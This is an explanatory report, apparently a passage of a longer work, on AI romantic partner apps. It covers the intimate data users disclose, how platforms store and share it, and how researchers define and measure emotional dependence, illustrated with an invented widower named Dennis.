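# Emotional dependence on AI partners and the disclosure of intimate data

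## AI partners and the records they keep

An AI partner is a chatbot character with which a person has a romantic or sexual relationship. The character runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. Most of the relationship takes place through typed messages and, on many services, voice calls and pictures. People flirt with their AI partners, write sex scenes with them and wish them good night, and some get engaged to them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members, quotes one member's announcement that a chatbot named Kasper had proposed after five months of dating.

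People also tell an AI partner things they tell almost nobody else, about sexual fantasies, a death in the family, old traumas, illnesses and money. The platform (the company and service that run the AI partner) hosts these conversations on its servers and keeps a record of them, even though the conversations feel private. Some users also become emotionally dependent, meaning that they rely on the AI partner to manage their feelings, suffer without it and find it hard to cut back. These users have a strong reason to stay on a platform to which they have already disclosed a great deal.

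### Where people find an AI partner

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 users and then examined the 14 services those users named. These were six companion apps, three role-play platforms and five general-purpose assistants.

Developers build companion apps for the relationship itself. Replika, launched in 2017, and Nomi.ai are Western examples, and MaoXiang is a Chinese one. The user gets a lasting character with a name and a personality, and comes back to it for months.

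Role-play platforms, of which Character.AI is the best known, start with a story. Users create a character on Character.AI by giving it a name, a picture, an opening greeting, a few core personality traits and some narration to start the scene, as Lopez and Taylor (2026) describe in *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?*. They can then publish the character for other people to talk to, as Giella (2026) explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Many of the characters are film heroes or celebrities.

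General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek have no romantic purpose, but a user can make one a partner by typing instructions about who it should be or by letting the tone of conversation drift. This drift seems to be common. Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed 1,506 posts from the Reddit forum and found that relationships often developed unintentionally from practical use. Discussion of ChatGPT was prominent among the most viewed posts. The researchers could collect only the forum's top-ranked posts, so the stories that members liked best are over-represented.

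These types of service overlap. People use Character.AI to practise foreign languages. Grok, the general-purpose assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, offered a companion mode when Ma and colleagues examined it in the summer of 2025. Google bans companionship on Gemini and blocks most attempts at role-play, but one of the 17 interviewees had still used it for romance. A romance with a general-purpose assistant, unlike one on a companion app, may be recorded in the same account as the person's tax questions and job applications.

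### How many people have one

Survey results vary widely depending on the questions asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. About half used chatbots, 44% used ChatGPT, and one in ten turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The accompanying chart, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows that 4% used one for companionship.

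Companionship includes more than romance, so 4% is probably too high for AI partners. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users", but its definition includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the previous six months. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI, and 9% had used a chatbot for romantic chat, or about 2.4% of online adults. The polling firm Verasight surveyed samples of 1,000. Its *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (May 2026) reports that 35% of adults had tried such an app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, from six months earlier, reports that 6% had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot.

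A few per cent of adults appear to have AI partners, though the exact share is quite uncertain. Even 2% of American adults would be more than five million people.

The platforms' own numbers are bigger because they are worldwide and cover every kind of use. Character.AI had around 20 million monthly users in February 2026, according to a figure cited in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026). In a court filing that October, the company gave a total of about 163 million current and past users, as reported in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026). Neither figure separates romances from fan fiction and idle chat. Past users far outnumber present ones, which matters because a platform may hold records on people who stopped using it long ago.

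### Breadth and depth

Self-disclosure means telling another party something personal about oneself. Chatbot researchers mostly base their measures of it on social penetration theory, an account of how people grow closer by steadily telling each other more. Lopez and Taylor set out the two most important measures, which are breadth (the number of topics a person covers) and depth (how intimate the details are). A person can cover many topics without revealing anything intimate, or discuss only one and hold nothing back.

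Dennis, an invented example, is a 58-year-old widower who installs a companion app six months after his wife's death and names its character Nell. In the first week they talk about the weather, football and cooking, and he mentions his wife. By the second month he has also mentioned his job at a bus depot, his bad knee and a son who seldom rings. His disclosures have gained breadth but little depth. In the fourth month he tells Nell that on the night his wife died he had gone home to sleep, and the hospital rang at four. This adds depth to a topic he had already raised, and he had never told anyone about it before. By the sixth month he has also told Nell about his sleeping tablets, the life insurance money and what he misses sexually.

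Dennis gradually gave a company his medical, financial and sexual history through his conversations with Nell, his AI partner, without ever deciding to do so. Azam and colleagues describe disclosure to romantic chatbots as often cumulative in this way, with confessions, grief and daily routines building up over a long period.

### What happens to one message

Suppose that at 11.40 one night in the fourth month Dennis types that he was not there when she died.

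The app sends the user's sentence over the internet to the platform's server. Encryption normally protects it from eavesdroppers on the way, but the server needs readable text to answer, so the platform can read it.

Software on the server then assembles a much longer text containing Nell's character description, the recent conversation, perhaps some saved facts about Dennis, and his new sentence at the end. It sends this text to the language model, which generates Nell's reply a fragment at a time. The model ordinarily retains nothing between messages, so Nell seems to know Dennis because the software supplies the earlier material each time. Without a stored history, she would treat him as a stranger every evening, so the familiarity he comes for depends on some record-keeping.

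Next the platform saves his message and the reply in the chat history, which holds all the text, images and audio the two have exchanged. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, and its users talk with characters for weeks or months. Companies often use servers that belong to someone else. Rijo reports that Character.AI asked a court for permission to pay up to $2.5 million to the outside vendors that store its data and run its platform.

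If the app has a memory feature, another program picks out details that seem worth keeping, for instance that Dennis's wife died in the spring and that he feels guilty about his absence. It saves these as notes for later conversations. On six of the 14 services that Ma and colleagues examined, users could view and edit such notes.

A software filter may check the message, the reply or both for forbidden or alarming content, such as sexual material involving children or a threat of suicide. It can block the text, show a helpline number or pass the conversation to a human moderator. People at the company may also read the conversation for other reasons. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Governance of Intimacy*, studied the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms. All three Western companies, which run Grok's companion Ani, Nomi.ai and Replika, reserved the right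 for authorised staff to look at users' content. In Grok's case, the reasons include improving product features. Outsiders cannot learn from these documents how often anyone reads a conversation like Dennis's.

Dennis doesn't know that people can avoid most of this by running a language model on their own computer. A few do, but it takes some technical skill.

### Four layers of data

By the end of the winter the platform may hold four different sorts of information about him.

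| Layer | What it contains | In Dennis's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the user says | Messages, photos, voice recordings | The account of the night in the hospital |
| What the system remembers | Short notes from the memory feature | "Widowed in spring. Feels guilty. Son is distant." |
| What the system infers | Conclusions that the user never stated | Probably depressed, lives alone, has savings |
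| Metadata | Data about the connection, device, account and timing | IP address, phone model, payment record, 11.40 at night |

Privacy policies do not always make clear that a service collects chats. Ma and colleagues could read the policies of 13 of the 14 services they studied. Ten listed chats among the data collected, while those of Kajiwoto, Nomi.ai and Rubii did not. Those three services very likely keep conversations anyway, since their characters are supposed to last. Zhan and colleagues found that Nomi.ai's policy mentions information that users "directly provide to us", which covers nearly anything.

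In five of the 13 policies, including Character.AI's, the company also said it did not use sensitive details, such as religion, sexual orientation and criminal record. Yet the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), says Character.AI collected private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. Both statements can be true, because a company that doesn't ask for sexual orientation on its sign-up form may still hold that information in the chat history, in the user's own words.

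The inferences a platform draws are the hardest layer to see from outside. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier journalistic and technical audits showing that chat logs are enough to work out a person's daily routines, sexuality and experiences of illness. These findings are stronger evidence of what somebody could do with the logs than of what any given platform does. An inference can also be wrong, and Dennis wouldn't know to correct a label he has never seen.

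Metadata can link the rest of this data to a real person. An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, usually reveals the user's rough location. Twelve of the 13 policies mentioned technical identifiers like this, and 11 mentioned location. The policies of three Chinese services, XingYe, DouBao and MaoXiang, also listed data about other apps running on the user's device. Zhan and colleagues found that the policies of Replika and MaoXiang included face and head movements. Dennis signed up under a nickname, but he pays by card and uses the app from the same flat every night, so the nickname does little to hide his identity from a company that has those details.

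### The other parties

From where Dennis sits there are two of them, himself and Nell. Ma and colleagues found several more parties around the couples they studied.

The platform runs the service, sets the rules and holds the record. Moderators, who may be employees or work for another firm, enforce the rules. XingYe's policy, for example, refers to moderation by a third party. If the user did not make the character, another person, often an ordinary user of the same site, wrote the description that shapes how it talks. This creator can withdraw or sell the character, and the people attached to it then lose their partner without any say.

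A separate company may also supply the language model. Kajiwoto and Rubii let users choose among models, often from different companies. When the supplier runs the model on its own machines, the platform has to send it the conversation to get a reply, so a second company receives what the user wrote. Zhan and colleagues found that all six platforms they studied acknowledged sharing data with third parties of some kind, and that none gave detailed criteria for when they do so.

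Sometimes other users are present as well. Kajiwoto lets several people talk with one AI partner in a live room, where anything a person tells the partner reaches everyone. The platform itself can also be sold. Dent (2026) reported in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and had agreed by December to sell itself to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC.

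## Why people tell AI partners about fantasies, grief and trauma

Dennis had ordinary reasons for telling Nell about the night in the hospital, and he wasn't thinking about moderators, model suppliers or whoever might buy the company when he did. He would have had the same reasons even if he weren't emotionally dependent on the app. Psychologists identified most of these reasons by studying how people talk to one another, long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

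### What makes people open up

Researchers take the measures of breadth and depth from social penetration theory, which the American psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. They argued that people weigh the possible benefits of a disclosure, such as comfort or advice, against the risks, such as ridicule or gossip. If a small disclosure goes well, the next one looks less risky, so people work inwards from their taste in music to their fears. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* places fear and distress in the deepest layer in its summary of the theory.

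Nearly every small disclosure to an AI partner goes well, because it replies kindly to almost anything and has no friends in common with the user. Some users open up step by step. McStay (2022), in *Replika in the Metaverse*, describes interviews that Skjuve and colleagues held with 18 Replika users, whose conversations moved from the superficial to the emotional as they came to trust the app. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in their research review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, cite other Replika users who disclosed a great deal early on. They also cite a study in which disclosure to a chatbot called Mitsuku fell over three weeks. Its participants had little experience of chatbots and were talking to Mitsuku because researchers had asked them to. Somebody who has chosen an AI partner may well open up step by step, as Altman and Taylor predicted.

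Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's intimacy process model describes a single exchange. A person reveals something, the other party responds, and the person judges whether the response shows understanding, validation and care. If it seems to, the person feels closer and is more willing to reveal something else. This depends on how the response comes across, and chatbots do well at that. Suppose Nell replies to Dennis by repeating that he had gone home exhausted, adding that anyone would have done the same, and asking how he has been sleeping since. Dennis feels understood because Nell restates what he wrote, validated because Nell excuses him, and cared for because Nell asks how he is.

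People can feel understood by even a very simple program. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, mostly turned users' own sentences back into questions, yet Smith and colleagues recount that some users felt it understood them and asked for time alone with it. Modern chatbots give far better replies. In one experiment in their review, people rated empathic messages from a GPT model as more compassionate than messages from trained crisis-line workers. Users generally know they are talking to a program and feel comforted anyway. But in another experiment, people who talked for 20 minutes with a human or with Replika found the humans more responsive and likable, although the chatbot was more positive. This may be because people value kindness less when the source could not have withheld it.

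People sometimes tell a fellow passenger things they have never told their families, because they will never meet the passenger again. Psychologists call this the "stranger on the train" effect. An AI partner similarly won't repeat a confession to anyone the user knows, but the user keeps coming back to it and wants it to remember.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested these two qualities separately in an experiment with 127 people in the United States. Half talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as a friendly stranger who would remember nothing, and half to a "friendly companion" that promised to get to know them. Everyone had two short conversations a day apart, one about hobbies such as books and cooking and one about loneliness and loss. People who got the painful questions on the first day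 felt more comfortable with the stranger, by about 5.9 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. When those questions came on the second day, comfort was about the same in both groups, and people enjoyed the companion more.

It seems that an early confession is easier when the chatbot promises to forget it, and that small talk can make up for the lack of such a promise. The conversations typically lasted three minutes, and the two groups didn't differ reliably in how much they wrote, so this is evidence about comfort more than about what people revealed. The team logged every message to fix faults and count words, including messages to the chatbot that had promised to forget. Nobody on the team read them, but anyone who believed the promise would have been wrong to think that no record was kept.

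In 2004 the psychologist John Suler described an "online disinhibition effect", the tendency of people to say things online that they would never say face to face. Nobody sees them blush, they don't see anybody frown, and they can use a made-up name. All this is true of a chat with an AI partner, which also has no human at the other end to be embarrassed in front of. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites an older analysis in which Weisband and Kiesler pooled earlier studies and found that people disclosed more on computer forms than by traditional methods. Weisband and Kiesler put this down partly to "the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer", which is false in the case of an AI partner.

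### Telling a machine and telling a person

It would be natural to conclude that people tell machines more than they tell each other. The experiments give only mixed support for this.

Gratch and colleagues had people talk with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked about topics such as sleep and mood. They told half the participants that software was controlling her, and the other half that a colleague was watching from the next room and controlling her. Regardless of what they told people, software really controlled her in some conversations and a human in others. Among the 154 people analysed, those who believed software was controlling her reported less fear of judgement (16.5 against 18.6 on the questionnaire) and less effort to make a good impression. Who was actually in control made no difference to either.

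That paper reports how people felt about disclosing but not how much they disclosed. In a 2014 journal article from the same group, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was involved in the conversation, according to USC Today, the university's news site. However, both papers compare a machine with a hidden observer, who would put most people off. One participant who complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there," might still have talked freely to a friend.

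In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether confiding in a chatbot does people as much good as confiding in a person, as one of them explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either their feelings or plain facts, and to believe they were talking to either a chatbot or a human. According to McStay, the 98 participants benefited equally whichever listener they thought they had, and talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. No real chatbot was involved, so the experiment tested the effect of people's beliefs about the listener, not the quality of any software.

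In *Digital Confessions* (2024), Croes, Antheunis and colleagues report an experiment in which 286 people talked to either a human or a chatbot. The two groups rated their own disclosures as equally intimate. People feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these differences may have cancelled each other out. The only factor that directly affected intimacy was how anonymous people felt.

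Most of this work predates good language models or didn't use them. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) did use one, Google's PaLM 2, but that model is now very old. In the study, 492 university students went through a 15-minute exchange of questions designed to turn strangers into friends. They read answers that either a person or the model had written beforehand. When the questions were personal and all the students believed their partner was human, those who read the model's answers felt closer to their partner (4.5 against 3.9 on a nine-step scale). They also used slightly more words about themselves, their feelings and other people, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

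The advantage depended on students believing that the partner was human. Students who were told it was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it, whether a person or an AI had written the text. They still grew closer to the partner over the 15 minutes. The study excluded people who had mental health problems or were in therapy, who may have the most to confide.

A much smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam, even though most suspected that Sam was also a chatbot, but their answers to D12 were more emotional.

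On the whole, people don't tell a machine more than they would tell a willing human stranger. They worry less about being judged by it, and they also make less effort with it. But all of these experiments gave participants a listener. Dennis had no willing stranger to talk to at 11.40 at night, so he could tell either Nell or nobody. A chatbot could greatly increase how much someone in his position discloses, even if it is no better than a person at getting people to open up.

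### Fantasies

Someone who describes a sexual fantasy to a spouse risks disgusting a person they live with. Frances and Noorily argue in Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026) that chatbots feel free of judgement because the conversation appears private, and that a warm reply can relieve shame for a while. Their article is a commentary and offers no data on this, but users' behaviour is consistent with it. Five of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed had both a human and an AI partner, and some hid the AI partner because they expected not to be understood. Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 227 forum threads about Replika, about 11% of which included discussion of using the app to explore same-sex or other non-heterosexual encounters.

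Role-play also lets people explore a fantasy without saying "I want this", because they can attribute the desire to a character or the plot. Often someone else has already written the opening, so the user only has to play along. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play characters on Character.AI, reports that 63% of the popular ones had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, and about a quarter had descriptions involving a power dynamic. But users still write their own half of the scene, and after a few weeks their choices reveal a good deal about what they like.

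Fantasy also seems to be central to the relationships. In *Understanding Human-Chatbot Romance*, Ebner and Szczuka (2025) surveyed 92 people who had a chatbot as a partner and looked for traits associated with an intense relationship. A tendency towards romantic fantasy explained more of the variation in intensity than anything else they measured. Seeing the chatbot as humanlike also contributed, as did avoidant attachment, a habit of keeping other people at a distance. Loneliness did not predict intensity. In 15 interviews, users said they used fantasy to shape their conversations and wanted the chatbot to feel as human as possible.

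The result for loneliness is surprising because earlier studies cited in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) give loneliness, isolation and disappointment with human relationships as the main reasons people turn to AI companions. Both findings could be right if loneliness leads people to an AI partner but has little to do with how strongly they come to feel about it. Everyone in Ebner and Szczuka's sample already had an AI partner, and 92 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

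Ebner and Szczuka measured the intensity of relationships rather than disclosure, but the two are hard to separate with AI partners. People can keep a daydream about a human lover to themselves, whereas a chatbot can only respond to a fantasy that the user has typed or spoken. The people with the most intense relationships therefore probably also have the most fantasies on record.

### Grief

Grief often outlasts the sympathy of friends, who have troubles of their own, and the bereaved person begins to feel like a burden. As Smith and colleagues point out, an AI partner doesn't sleep, has no job and can't get bored. The user also owes it nothing in return. In *The Real Her?*, Zhang and Li (2025) interviewed 14 Chinese women who had AI partners. One said that worrying about people's emotional reactions put her under more pressure when she talked to them, and that she didn't have to worry about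 this with an AI.

People tell chatbots about their sadness. In *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, Chin, Song and colleagues (2023) analysed 152,783 messages containing "sad" or "depress" from conversations with SimSimi, a chatbot for small talk, between 2016 and 2020. About half of the messages expressed emotional vulnerability, compared with under 8% of a set of tweets about depression. The tweets came from another study built around a single hashtag, so the comparison is weak, but the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real. Users seldom asked SimSimi for advice on their daily difficulties and seemed to want a listener instead.

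Users in Canada, Britain and the United States mentioned death more often than users in the five Asian countries in the data. This is weak evidence about mourning, because Chin and colleagues didn't know which users were bereaved. A message about death might come from a widower, a suicidal teenager or someone making a joke. Cox and colleagues came a little closer to measuring grief by asking people about losses that still caused them pain, but they asked this alongside three other questions about loneliness and closeness, so their results don't isolate grief either.

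Some bereaved people have a chatbot play the person who died. Replika grew out of a chatbot that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built from a dead friend's text messages. These users disclose intimate details for a different reason. They want to resume a conversation with someone who already knew those details, and they have to supply them to make the illusion work. If Dennis wanted Nell to talk like his wife, he would have to give the platform her old messages, her nickname for him and perhaps the quarrel they never settled. Much of this would be her private life as well as his, and she could not have agreed to it.

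### Trauma

Survivors of assault or abuse may fear that a listener will doubt them, and some have already told someone who did. A typical chatbot reply accepts the account and expresses sympathy, with no request for proof. Survivors can also control the pace. They can type half a sentence to an AI partner, close the app and come back a week later, which they can't easily do in a police interview.

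Users keep this control only as long as the chatbot doesn't press them. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, some people found the companion chatbot intrusive when it asked about loneliness and loss in the first conversation. One said that less personal questions at the start would have made them more willing to disclose.

Soldiers provide some direct evidence about trauma. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, though equipment failures left 24 in the analysis. Each soldier answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress, such as nightmares about a frightening experience. They answered on the official health form, on an anonymised version of it at a computer, and aloud to the same kind of virtual interviewer as in the 2014 studies. They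 reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. A second, larger sample that included veterans showed a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant.

The soldiers had an obvious reason to hold back on the official form, which goes into their military record and can affect their careers. It's less obvious why they told the interviewer more than they put on the anonymous form. Lucas and colleagues credit rapport, since the interviewer nodded, sympathised and asked follow-up questions. They may be right, but the interview also came after the anonymous form and used slightly different wording, and either of these could have raised the number of symptoms they reported.

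These soldiers feared a permanent file with their name on it, and they spoke more freely when they believed their answers would stay out of it. Survivors of abuse may be more afraid of not being believed, so the result might not apply to them. But it suggests how someone could feel safe telling an AI partner about a trauma while building up such a file in an account linked to their own payment card and phone.

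### People who hold back or make things up

Many users are more guarded than Dennis. Some of the women Zhang and Li interviewed gave their AI partner only a general impression of themselves, and one said she never gave it precise information. People who talked to the companion chatbot in the experiment by Cox and colleagues said they kept their answers vague or left out names. On role-play platforms, users routinely write as somebody else. Interview studies may also exaggerate how open users are, because people willing to discuss an AI romance with a researcher are probably more forthcoming than average. One could reasonably doubt that a typical chat history contains much that is both intimate and true.

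Some evidence goes against this doubt. Participants in the same experiment rated their own honesty at about 6.5 out of 7, whichever chatbot they had. Nobody checked their answers, though, and they may have been honest but vague. Several of the women in Zhang and Li's study said they talked to the AI as their real selves, including one who changed only her name.

Holding back also protects some information much better than other information. Guarded users tend to omit names and places, which the metadata may reveal anyway, but they still share their feelings because that is what they came to talk about. A married man who invents a character, such as a single woman in a love story, gives the platform a false biography but quite possibly reveals a real desire. Anyone who reads the log later will struggle to tell which parts are true. This can also hurt the user, because a system that draws conclusions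 from stored text might treat a fictional assault as real.

### What people gain by telling

Mental health experts often recommend talking about painful experiences because it can reduce stress and help people think them through, as Cox and colleagues note. Much of the benefit seems to remain when the listener is a machine. In the experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner, people who thought they were confiding in a chatbot benefited as much as those who confided in a person. Earlier studies cited in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describe people finding relief in telling an AI things they might avoid telling a human partner.

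In one study that Smith and colleagues review, a 15-minute conversation with a companion chatbot built on GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as an online chat with a human, and more than watching videos. People who repeated the conversation daily for a week felt less lonely after each one, although the first day brought the largest drop. Some Replika users say that the app helped them with social anxiety and that they now do things they used to be afraid of. In a survey of 101 Replika users, people felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone they were asked about except a close family member. They had chosen to keep using it, so they were bound to be fonder of it than people who had given up.

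Most of these studies measured people's feelings within minutes or days, and many relied on small groups of volunteers or enthusiasts. They are good evidence that people feel real relief at the time, but much weaker evidence that the relief lasts for months or helps someone who confides only in a chatbot.

A chatbot also can't provide some of the help that may follow from confiding in a person. Smith and colleagues mention hugs, lifts from the airport and food for a sick friend. Dennis may well feel better for having told Nell about the hospital, but his son, who could come round and sit with him, still doesn't know about it.

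## What emotional dependence and vulnerability mean, and who is affected

By the following spring, Dennis talks to Nell every night before bed. One evening the app is down for maintenance, and he tries it every few minutes and is still awake at three. Twice he has decided to talk to Nell only on weekends, and both times he gave in by Tuesday.

Dennis has become emotionally dependent on Nell. He relies on her to manage his feelings, suffers without her and finds it hard to cut back. Dependence requires all three, because many people who aren't dependent meet one of them. For example, anyone who phones a sister after a bad day relies on her to manage their feelings.

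Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) used a similar definition in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. They asked those who used AI for company how far they agreed with four statements. The statements, all of which Dennis would agree with, covered relying on the AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when the usual app was unavailable, finding it hard to stop or limit the conversations, and struggling to manage emotions without them.

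### Frequent use, attachment, love and addiction

Frequent use is the easiest of these to measure and to mistake for dependence. Chen and colleagues point out that two people can talk to an AI equally often but rely on it to very different degrees. For example, one may use it to pass a dull evening and the other to cope with distress at night.

Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person turns to a partner for comfort and fears losing them. Most happily married people are attached in this way and can still spend a week apart. A user who is attached to an AI partner becomes dependent when they cope badly without it and can't easily cut back on using it.

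Love is how much someone values and cares for a partner, which is different from depending on them. Someone can love an AI partner and still manage well without it for two weeks, or depend on one they strongly dislike. Love may still lead to dependence, however. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, one of which divided love for ChatGPT into intimacy, passion and commitment and linked these to emotional dependence.

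Researchers usually call an activity an addiction when it dominates a person's thoughts, takes increasing amounts to satisfy, causes withdrawal when it stops and damages the rest of life. Someone could depend on a half-hour chat every night for years without wanting more or missing a day's work. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to companion chatbots, and Dagnino and colleagues found that researchers disagree about what the word means. Some treat dependence and addiction as the same thing, while one paper uses "addiction" only for severe harm to health and social life.

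### Three hard cases

Suppose a student role-plays on Character.AI for four hours a night and says she could stop whenever she liked. If she is right, she isn't dependent, despite the hours. But people addicted to cigarettes say the same thing, so how she coped the last time she spent a week offline is better evidence than her prediction. If she missed the story but slept well and was cheerful, she isn't dependent, though her heavy use will still have produced an enormous chat history.

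A person can be dependent on an AI companion while rarely using it. A man might open his companion app only twice a month, always at the start of a panic attack. Such people probably exist. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), quotes a participant who found that the characters helped with panic attacks better than humans did. If the man couldn't give up his two conversations a month, he is dependent, but measuring his screen time would not reveal it. Another light user might panic when the app won't load because she thinks the company has closed and her partner is gone for good. She is attached and afraid of a loss, but if she is fine once the app returns, she may not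 be dependent.

The last case is a woman who calls her chatbot her husband, talks to him every evening and is happy. She has friends, and she enjoyed a week's walking holiday without him. She is attached and perhaps in love. She would grieve if the platform deleted him, but that would not prove she was dependent on him, any more than a widow's grief proves she was dependent on her husband.

One could fairly object that her contentment proves little, because an AI partner is nearly always available. A person who never has to go without it can't easily find out what that would be like. The walking holiday is therefore important evidence in her case. For users who have never had such a break, there may be no way to tell whether they are dependent until they lose access.

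### The questionnaires and their faults

Researchers nearly always measure dependence by asking people to agree or disagree with statements, and the results depend heavily on which statements they choose. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used one set with ChatGPT users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Zhang and colleagues used another set with Character.AI users. Dagnino and colleagues closely examined a third, from a study of students.

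| Statement | Used or discussed by | What agreement may show |
|---|---|---|
| "Without conversations with AI, I find it difficult to manage my emotions" | Chen and colleagues | Emotional dependence |
| "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" | Dagnino and colleagues | Compulsive use, whether for comfort or for essays |
| "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" | Dagnino and colleagues | Attachment |
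| "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information" | Dagnino and colleagues | That ChatGPT is useful |
| "I will feel upset if I lose access to ChatGPT" | Phang and colleagues | Dependence, attachment or a deadline at work |
| "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available" | Zhang and colleagues | Attachment or simple enjoyment |

The student study combined the three statements that Dagnino and colleagues discuss with similar ones into a single score. The contented wife could score quite highly by calling her husband an intimate friend, and so could someone who has merely stopped using search engines.

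Researchers adapted many of the questionnaires from scales for social media, smartphone and computer use, and one study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is based on the psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder. The scale of Dependence on AI covers, among other things, the need to maintain an up-to-date image and the fear of becoming obsolete. These are career worries, yet several later studies used the scale to measure dependence in general. Dagnino and colleagues object that scales copied from addiction research assume that heavy reliance on AI works like gambling or gaming, when researchers still need to find out whether it does.

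The mismatch is worst for emotional dependence. Six studies in the review set out to examine it, but by the reviewers' reading of the questions, four measured compulsive use, one used a mixture, and only one measured emotional dependence. More than half of the 37 studies recruited university students, and almost all relied on surveys. The literature therefore covers compulsive ChatGPT use among students better than emotional dependence among groups such as widowers.

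The four statements from Guangzhou are better because they cover feelings and control and leave out friendship and hours of use. They are also consistent, in that people who agreed with one tended to agree with the others. But Chen and colleagues wrote them for their own survey, tested them on 168 people and set no score above which someone counts as dependent. No questionnaire so far can reliably identify which users are dependent.

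### How common it is

Phang and colleagues studied the question by running automatic classifiers over people's conversations with ChatGPT. They report more than 3 million conversations in their description of the method, but more than 4 million in one version of the paper's summary. Each classifier was a language model that answered a question about a conversation, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support. No human read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels.

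They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion. They compared a random sample of its users with heavy users, defined as anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The heavy users showed more signs of emotion on every classifier. But most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who mainly spoke English rarely set off most of the classifiers. Only about the top tenth showed regular emotional use, and a handful showed it in over half of their conversations. Over the following weeks, these signs held steady or declined for most heavy users and increased for a few.

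OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare. This fairly describes conversations but doesn't give the number of dependent people. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so one in a thousand would have been over 400,000 people. The classifiers also detect dependence poorly. The one for distress when the chatbot is unavailable also covers frustration when it fails to do what the user wants, so it could flag a programmer who is annoyed by a bad answer. It would also miss Dennis's dependence on any night when the app was working.

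The survey in the same project gives a much warmer picture. In November 2024, 4,076 voice users answered a pop-up questionnaire on ChatGPT's website.

| Agreed or strongly agreed | Random voice users | Heavy voice users |
|---|---|---|
| Would be upset to lose access for a time | 62% | 65% |
| Would be upset if its "personality" changed significantly | 32% | 38% |
| Consider ChatGPT a friend | 32% | 42% |
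| Find it more comfortable than talking face to face | 37% | 41% |
| Can tell it things they aren't comfortable telling others | 56% | 58% |

These figures are surely too high for ChatGPT users as a whole. People chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, and those who like ChatGPT were probably more willing to do so. All respondents used voice mode, which most users did not. The first row isn't a reliable measure of dependence either, since people also get upset when their email stops working. Heavy users were barely more likely than the others to say they could tell ChatGPT things they kept from people. Such openness seems to be widespread and doesn't require an unusual bond.

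The survey and classifier results don't really conflict, because someone may think of ChatGPT as a friend and still use it mostly for recipes and spreadsheets. When Phang and colleagues matched survey answers to conversations for about 400 heavy users, ChatGPT used a pet name in 11% of conversations with those who strongly agreed that it was a friend, compared with less than 1% with those who strongly disagreed.

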